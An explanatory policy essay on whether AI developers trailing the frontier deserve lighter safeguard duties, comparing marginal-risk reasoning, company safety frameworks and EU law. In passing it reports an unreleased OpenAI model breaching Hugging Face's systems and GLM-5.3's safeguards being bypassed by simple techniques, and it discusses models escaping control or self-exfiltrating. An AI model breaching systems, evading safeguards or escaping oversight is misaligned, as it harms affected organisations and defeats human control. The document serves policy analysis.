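# Should AI developers behind the frontier have weaker safeguard duties than the leader?

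## What would it mean for a developer's safety duties to depend on its rivals?

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models add safeguards that make it harder to use the models to, for example, break into computer networks or make biological weapons. These safeguards take time and money, and people disagree about how much each developer should be required to do. Some company policies and laws already let a developer's duties depend on what other developers have released. The reasoning is that a company adds little danger by releasing a model that only matches what people can get elsewhere, so it might have weaker duties than the company that first released a model that capable.

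In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe how Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers got a similar model, and that head start lasted about five months.

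In mid-August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced the model GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the public download for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Z.ai then let anyone download the model under a licence that permits almost any use, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai had itself given much the same warning about the model's skill at hacking.

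When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a model with these skills already existed, but very few people could use it, whereas anyone can use GLM-5.3. A third company might then release a similar model in October and point out that GLM-5.3 is already on hard drives around the world and can't be recalled. The question is whether either company may do less to protect the public than Anthropic did, on the ground that a similar model already existed.

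### Leaders, followers and safeguards

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any released model has reached at a given time. A leader is a developer whose newest model sets the frontier in the capability at issue. A follower is a developer whose best model only matches capabilities that others have already released. A company can lead in one capability and follow in another. In August 2026, Z.ai was fairly clearly a follower in hacking. The reporters Baptista and Chen cited Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

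Policy documents often use "frontier" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped write, applies the term to any particularly capable general-purpose model. Under that definition, a follower whose model matches the leader's is also a frontier developer.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that catch misuse, restrict access to the most sensitive functions, and protect the model against theft. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the policy (or a law) requires stronger safeguards.

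The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how these policies typically work. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. Meta's example is doctoral-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where someone wants to build a biological weapon. A model with such an ability crosses the threshold, so the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The developer could compare its model with rivals' at either step. It might argue that its model does not cross the threshold because other models already offer the same help, or it might accept that the model crosses the threshold but argue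 that fewer safeguards will do.

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. This limits what safeguards can achieve. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can retrain an open-weight model to undo its refusals or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. They can do so on their own machines, where no company monitors them. A developer can fix a fault in a closed model for every user at once, but for an open-weight model it can only publish a fix. It cannot make anyone install the fix or withdraw the copies already in circulation.

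### Risk compared with what?

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, regardless of what else exists. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. Developers tend to prefer the marginal figure, partly for a practical reason. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can put a reliable number on the absolute risk, but a comparison can still be informative when the absolute probabilities are uncertain (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

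The marginal figure is meaningless without a stated baseline. Suppose criminals would use a follower's new model in 100 serious cyberattacks a year (an invented number). They could have carried out some of those attacks without it, but how many depends on what else we assume they have.

| Baseline | Attacks they could have carried out anyway | Attacks the model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI at all | 5 | 95 |
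| The AI tools of a past year, such as 2023 | 20 | 80 |
| The developer's own last model | 60 | 40 |
| A rival's model, free to download | 95 | 5 |

The model and its absolute risk are the same in every row, yet a developer could truthfully report that the model adds 95 attacks or that it adds 5.

Williams and colleagues list these kinds of baseline and one more, human performance on the same task. The choice of baseline also shapes uplift studies. In these, researchers give one group of people the AI model and another group the baseline, commonly just internet access, and compare how well the two groups do at a task. If the second group gets a rival's latest model, the measured uplift from a follower's model will probably be small.

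A fixed baseline is the set of tools available at a past date. A developer that uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline in 2026 measures how far its model goes beyond what people could do in 2023. A moving baseline includes whatever rivals have released so far, so a developer that uses one measures what its own release would change now. The developer's own last model is harder to classify as a baseline, because it changes with each of the developer's releases but doesn't depend on what rivals do.

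Sources use the term "marginal risk" differently. Williams and colleagues use it for a comparison with any baseline, whereas the Frontier Model Forum contrasts "marginal risk assessments" with "static historical standards" and so uses "marginal" only when the baseline moves. The 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems but despite its name may mean the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Claims of low marginal risk therefore often omit information that readers need to judge them.

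### Two meanings of "already available"

Even when a developer names a rival's model as its baseline, it leaves unclear what counts as an "already available" capability. The phrase may mean that some released model has the capability, though only behind working safeguards, or that anyone can use the capability in some model without effective safeguards.

Mythos Preview made advanced hacking skills available in the first sense only. A criminal who wanted them in May 2026 would have had to get past Anthropic's vetting or steal the model. GLM-5.3 made comparable skills available in the second sense. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on the same distinction when it urges defenders to act before today's frontier cyber capabilities become available "without the same safeguards".

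The two senses imply very different duties for the follower. If the capability exists only behind working safeguards, a follower that releases it unprotected gives criminals something they did not have. That follower does not belong in the last row of the table, because the criminals' real alternative is whatever unprotected tools they had before, perhaps the follower's own last model. If the capability is already available without safeguards, the last row roughly applies, and the follower's protections achieve less because some of the people they block could get the capability elsewhere. Much of the dispute over lighter duties depends on which sense is meant, and people on both sides often don't say which. Company policies also use both senses. In the extracts that Williams and colleagues collected, OpenAI's clause concerns a rival that releases a dangerous capability without "comparable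 safeguards", while Microsoft compares its models with "currently available tools and information", a phrase broad enough to include well-protected models.

Real cases often fall between the two labels. Z.ai did equip GLM-5.3 with safeguards, and according to Baptista and Chen it planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. The model still counts as unprotected because its safeguards usually failed against simple techniques, so the classification depends on tests of whether safeguards work, more than on whether they exist. Differences in skill also complicate the classification. After August 2026 a criminal could download a model with about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but Mythos 5, which scored much higher on the same test, was still available only to users Anthropic had vetted. A developer whose new model landed halfway between the two could not fairly call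 all of its capability "already available" in the second sense.

### How much safety is reasonable?

This still leaves open how much a developer should spend to remove a given amount of risk. British safety law has a well-worked test for that, called reasonable practicability, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner escapes the duty only by showing that the money, time and trouble needed to avert the risk are grossly disproportionate to it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the test today, offers two extreme examples. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Spending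 £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Between these extremes, the test favours safety, since a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

Suppose each of the 100 attacks in the earlier example causes £100,000 of harm, and a safeguard that would stop all criminal use of the follower's model costs £2 million a year. If criminals could otherwise use only the tools of 2023, the safeguard would prevent 80 attacks, or £8 million of harm, and the developer would clearly have to adopt it. If they could download a rival's model instead, the safeguard would prevent only 5 attacks, or £500,000 of harm, and would cost four times that amount. That would not automatically excuse the developer. HSE has no formula for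 when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and in its principles for inspectors it takes the view that the ratio of cost to benefit may need to be higher where the risk is greater. But the rival's model would give the developer an argument against adopting the safeguard that it would otherwise lack. The developer could not also argue that it is small or short of money, because HSE disregards a firm's ability to pay in order to keep competition fair.

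HSE wrote this guidance for places like mines, factories and building sites. A guard on a machine protects a worker's hand whatever the factory next door does. Deliberate misuse of AI is different, because someone turned away by one company can try another. How much harm one company's safeguard prevents therefore depends on what the other companies have done.

### Three kinds of duty

A rule about safeguards can treat a developer's position in three broad ways.

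A safety rule can impose the same duty on every developer. For example, all of them might have to report serious incidents or test their models for dangerous skills before release, whether their models are the best in the world or several years behind.

A rule can tie safeguard duties to absolute capability, so that safeguards are required when a model crosses a capability threshold, regardless of how many other models crossed it earlier. A small developer with a weak model then has few duties, but a follower that reaches the threshold five months after the leader has the same duties the leader had. If Mythos Preview's hacking skills called for strict controls in April, GLM-5.3 needed equally strict ones in August, and so will every later model with the same skills.

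A rule can also adjust the duty to what rivals have released. A model that crosses the threshold still attracts attention, but the safeguards it needs change as rivals release new models. A standard of reasonable practicability can have the same effect, even though its wording is identical for everyone, if whoever applies it counts only the harm that a safeguard prevents given what rivals already offer. Who can ask for relief depends on which releases count. Under a rule that counts only capabilities available without safeguards, Z.ai would have owed full protection in August 2026, and the imagined third company could have asked for relief in October. If the rule counted everything that any rival had released, Z.ai could have asked for relief too, by pointing to a model that almost nobody was allowed to use.

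## Which company policies let safeguards drop when rivals lack them?

At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly assessed risk relative to competitors' models, according to a survey by Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, in nearly opposite directions.

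Companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, so a clause shows what freedom a company wants to keep but is weaker evidence of what it will do.

### Anthropic's clause, 2023 to 2025

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could itself help to stop that actor.

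In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a much broader clause, which was still in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The clause applied when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be "small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

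The two clauses rest on different arguments. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to move faster because the world might need its AI for defence. The 2024 clause relied on the marginal-risk argument, that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would hardly matter. This later clause was also loose in places. It applied if a rival was on track to cross the threshold, even if the rival had released nothing. It didn't require Anthropic to stay safer than that rival, or to show that the added risk was small, which the clause assumed.

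### Version 3 and the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, instead lists what the company expects to do whatever other companies do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. It now describes its old promise as made without regard to what other developers did, which isn't quite accurate because the 2024 clause did take them into account.

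The gap between what Anthropic promises to do and what it recommends for the industry grows with capability. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its current protections, which include filters against misuse, access controls for trusted users and security against theft. It expects these to meet its industry recommendation. For more capable models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to create novel weapons, it recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, but its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as today's to more kinds of use. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

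Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is stricter than the 2025 version about existing protections. The 2025 version let Anthropic lower them if a rival lacked them. Version 3.4 has no such exception, although Anthropic may depart from the practices the policy describes if it reports the change. Anthropic has loosened its commitments mainly on safeguards it has not built yet.

Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

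| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
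| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for the case that matters most here, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The standard of proof also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence about every one of them, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information. A single secretive competitor could keep the commitment from applying.

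Anthropic has, however, tightened oversight of its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its regular Risk Report must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits it expects and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports, then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors. If the marginal-risk argument played a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant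 redactions.

### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security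 able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

The argument about careless rivals is mostly a forecast. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and by its own account it adopted its current protections alone and at reasonable cost. The argument from impossibility is stronger, but it depends on the argument about rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not have built a model if nobody could build the safeguard it required, and whether that outcome is good or bad depends on what other developers build in the meantime.

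In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. They valued the Risk Reports but noted that these still rely largely on self-reporting. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures, and they left open whether the update would do more good than harm.

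Williams and colleagues had made a related objection to the earlier clause, arguing that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one effectively sets the baseline for the industry. Anthropic fears that a careful company lets careless ones set the pace if it stops development, while its critics think that adjusting its safeguards to match theirs has the same effect. Who is right depends a good deal on whether other companies copy Anthropic. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so a looser policy could spread the same way.

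### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from 15 April of that year, has a short section on "marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a model that reaches one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as cybersecurity, on these conditions:

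- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

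These conditions are much stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 clause. The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to its rival's level, though repeated adjustments could still weaken safeguards across the field. Fortune (2025) reported that critics nevertheless singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. Williams and colleagues note that companies often can't see what safeguards a rival uses, and that the frameworks don't explain how a company would find out. Companies can find it difficult to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI reads the word "rigorously" strictly, it could seldom invoke the clause over a rival's model that it can't download and test.

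Another passage could have a similar effect without any of these conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient for every model that crosses a threshold. It considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no formal adjustment to announce. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight the group gives to this factor.

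However, OpenAI decides whether a model meets its High threshold in biology by comparing the help the model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't change whether a model counts as dangerous and needs strong safeguards, though it can affect how strong OpenAI decides those safeguards should be.

OpenAI has announced changes to the framework since then. In May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in a separate document on legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026). One of its unreleased models later breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and by mid-August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment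 and security during training, but not the clause about rivals. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, which suggests that the April 2025 clause still stood.

### Google's comparisons

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Read literally, the addition made the whole framework conditional.

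Google removed that line in September of the same year, but its policy still takes rivals into account. The company argues in the introduction to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It may recommend weaker protection against theft for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. For misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

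Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, keeps all of these passages, so the exception for models that others have matched is unchanged. It does raise the recommended security for dangerous biological, cyber and manipulation capabilities from "level 2" to "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google considers rivals' safeguards for misuse risks, but doesn't list them among the factors for models that could automate AI research or escape human control. It gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a criminal turned away from one model can use another, whereas a model that acts against its developer's wishes does so regardless of how rivals' models behave. For protection against theft, Google allows the comparison at every threshold, and matching the security of similar models is enough. Unlike OpenAI's policy, that passage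 doesn't require the developer to stay more protective than its rivals.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, favoured followers the most. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A developer whose model only matches a freely available rival can almost always argue that the scenario could happen anyway. Williams and colleagues noted that it was unclear how Meta applied the test.

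In 2026 Meta replaced it with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. A model that could do so on release is rated at least "High", and Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. The old phrase remains in one part of the critical tier, which covers models that would uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta can't mitigate. A follower's model might still fall outside that part, but it would be rated High, which requires the same reduction in risk before release.

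Whether a model is judged to "contribute" to an outcome depends largely on the baseline, and Meta chose one without AI. Its framework covers only outcomes that people can't bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". In its cyber scenarios, the test is whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be in a world without frontier AI.

Suppose Meta had wanted to release an open-weight model in October 2026 on the ground that GLM-5.3 was already out. Under the 2025 test, it could have argued that criminals would just use GLM-5.3 instead. The 2026 test excludes GLM-5.3 from the comparison, and Meta's model would probably count as High because of its hacking ability. Taken literally, the 2026 test would make it very hard for Meta to release the weights at all, since users can remove most safeguards.

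For each new model, Meta still picks a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and uses it to anticipate risks and identify safeguards that might suit. It also considers evaluations of other models, and incidents involving them, when it assesses the remaining risk. This leaves some room for judgement, but Meta has no written rule under which a competitor's weak safeguards justify weaker ones of its own. On paper, a follower's duty is therefore now close to what it would be if the follower had developed a comparable model first.

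Under frameworks published in February 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both compare a model with what is already available when deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. Microsoft explicitly includes current open-weight models in the comparison. Amazon asks whether the model provides material "uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, and its example is internet search, so it's unclear whether rival AI models count. This kind of comparison can reduce a follower's safeguard duties more than OpenAI's clause can, because a model below the threshold may need none of the safeguards that crossing it would require.

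### Do the clauses help leaders or followers?

Companies tend to justify these clauses publicly by describing a careful developer that faces a careless one. The careful developer might be the leader, with a reckless rival close behind, or a follower whose rival has already released a model without safeguards. The wording of a clause often helps a leader much more than a follower, or the reverse.

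| Policy | Leader with a careless rival close behind | Follower matching an unprotected public model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | May lower safeguards once the rival is about to cross the threshold | May lower safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Must hold back while its lead is significant; no promise to delay after that | No promise to delay, but current protections stay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | May adjust if the rival has crossed the same threshold | May adjust, but must stay more protective |
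| Google, 2026 | Little help unless public models are similarly capable | May count the rival's weak safeguards in its favour |
| Meta, 2025 | Little help | Can argue that its model isn't critical |
| Meta, 2026 | Little help | Little help |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | Little help | May fall below the threshold |

The entries for Anthropic's version 3 concern highly capable models, the only ones Anthropic promises to delay. If Anthropic were a follower, a careful leader would still restrain it but a careless one would not, because Anthropic has promised to match its competitors when they all have strong safeguards.

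OpenAI's clause could let the company lower its safeguards even when it leads, because the clause's thresholds are broad. Two models can both count as High in cybersecurity even if one is far better at hacking, as Mythos 5 was compared with GLM-5.3. If OpenAI had the stronger model, it could point to the weaker one as a rival above the same threshold. It would then only have to meet the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has.

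### Have companies used them?

OpenAI's use of its clause should be the easiest to spot, because the company has promised to announce it publicly. The release of GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, gave OpenAI a plausible occasion to use the clause in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections. The overview was published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

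This is only modest evidence that companies keep their safeguards up when rivals don't. Astra was well beyond GLM-5.3, so OpenAI could hardly have argued that it was matching a capability people already had. OpenAI also slowed its training after its own model broke into another company's systems, which is a strong reason for caution whatever competitors do.

Other companies could rely on comparisons with rivals while disclosing less. Meta has promised to publish test results for its reference class, so readers could see which competitors it used for comparison. Google treats rivals' safeguards as one factor in an internal assessment and has not promised to disclose when that factor decides the outcome. If Google had used GLM-5.3 to justify lighter safeguards on one of its own models, outsiders might never have found out.

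## Which laws and codes set lighter duties for developers behind the frontier?

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most capable AI models, and each law can give lighter duties to a developer behind the frontier. Only the EU decides this by comparing the developer's model with other companies' models. California and New York base these duties on how much computation the developer used and how much money it earns.

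### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". (A provider is roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market.) These providers must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3 means it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models.

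This standard rises as the frontier advances. A model that was among the most advanced in December 2025 may no longer meet it a year later because rivals have released better ones, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces these rules, doesn't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level.

The definition compares only capabilities, so a developer counts as behind even if every more advanced model is available only behind working safeguards. In that case, the developer's own model might be the first of its strength that criminals can use freely.

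The Act doesn't lighten the duties of a developer that has caught up with the leader, because any model that matches the most advanced models is in the class. A model a year behind might fall outside the class, but the Act doesn't specify how close counts as a match.

The Act uses training computation as a first test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

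The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It must show, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission weighs those results and how far the training computation exceeds the threshold. The provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties while it waits for a decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

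A provider can leave the class by showing that its model is behind the frontier, but not by pointing to its own safeguards. The Commission believes a well-protected frontier model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing.

This relief is all or nothing, because one decision removes every systemic-risk duty and leaves only the basic ones, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. In principle, a developer behind the frontier could get this relief for a model that is dangerous in absolute terms. But the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

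### A threshold that stays still

The compute threshold covers more developers behind the frontier each year, because they train larger models while the threshold stays the same. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, consider capability-based tests, or set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

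*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but to ease the burden on their own companies. The drafters based their argument on the Act's definition, which covers only the most advanced models. Neither argument depends on the claim that one more model of the same kind adds little risk.

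The Commission has been slow to change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had listed a review of the threshold for the year but was not prioritizing work on criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

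Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. A follower that has passed 10^25 operations and doesn't contest the presumption of systemic risk should expect those questions too.

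### The Code's relief for similar models

Providers that stay in the class can follow a voluntary code to meet their duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A provider qualifies separately for each risk.

1. It picks a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk process. In the full process, the reference model's provider identifies and analyses the risks, reduces them where necessary, finds them acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office.
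2. It shows that it knows enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It assumes it for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to run the full risk process on that model itself, including the weights.
3. It checks that there is no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
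4. It compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not open up materially different ways of causing harm, and it must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, in safeguards or anything else, that would materially increase the risk.

The provider must leave a wide safety margin where its information is poor. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had skipped.

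In return, the provider doesn't have to get independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a qualifying model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the updates it would otherwise send to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

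All of this relief concerns outside scrutiny and reporting. The provider must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. Weakening the safeguards could disqualify the provider from the relief, since the new model would then differ from the reference model in a way that increases the risk. The Code grants relief only if the reference model is safe, whereas the company clauses on marginal risk let a company do less when a rival has been careless.

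The relief probably helps leaders more than followers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. These are Anthropic's large, medium and small models, so its work on Opus could reduce the work needed on the other two. A follower usually can't use the leader's model this way because it can't inspect the weights.

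Using an open-weight rival as the reference model solves part of that problem, but if the model is newer, its developer must also have completed the risk process and reported to the AI Office. GLM-5.3 would be a poor choice even then, since its weak safeguards are a good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. Models from before July 2025 are easier to use because they never had to go through the process, but they become less useful each year, since a follower's new model will probably be more capable than they are.

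### Weaker than a model anyone can download

The Code's security rules have a much simpler exemption. Commitment 6 requires providers to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They must plan for threats from insiders and from outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

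The marginal-risk argument is most convincing here, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The exemption applies no matter who developed the downloadable model, even if that model has no safeguards and has never been assessed. GLM-5.3 could therefore qualify as the downloadable model, even though it would be a poor safe reference model.

The Code's exemption is narrower than the one in Google's policy, which also covers models that only match public ones. Under the Code, a model that exactly matches GLM-5.3 isn't inferior to it, so its developer has to protect it. That duty ends if the developer publishes the weights, but the developer must first judge that the risks of release are acceptable.

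The Code specifies that such comparisons are between single versions of models, but not whether an "inferior" model has to be worse than the downloadable one at everything or only overall. A follower's model might be worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at biology, which would give someone who wanted to build a biological weapon a reason to steal it. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which suggests that such a model should not be exempt.

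A second problem is that the exemption removes not only Commitment 6's protections against theft but also its measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems and to stop people or models from sabotaging training. The availability of a better model doesn't make an escape or sabotage any less harmful.

### Can a rival's model excuse weaker misuse safeguards?

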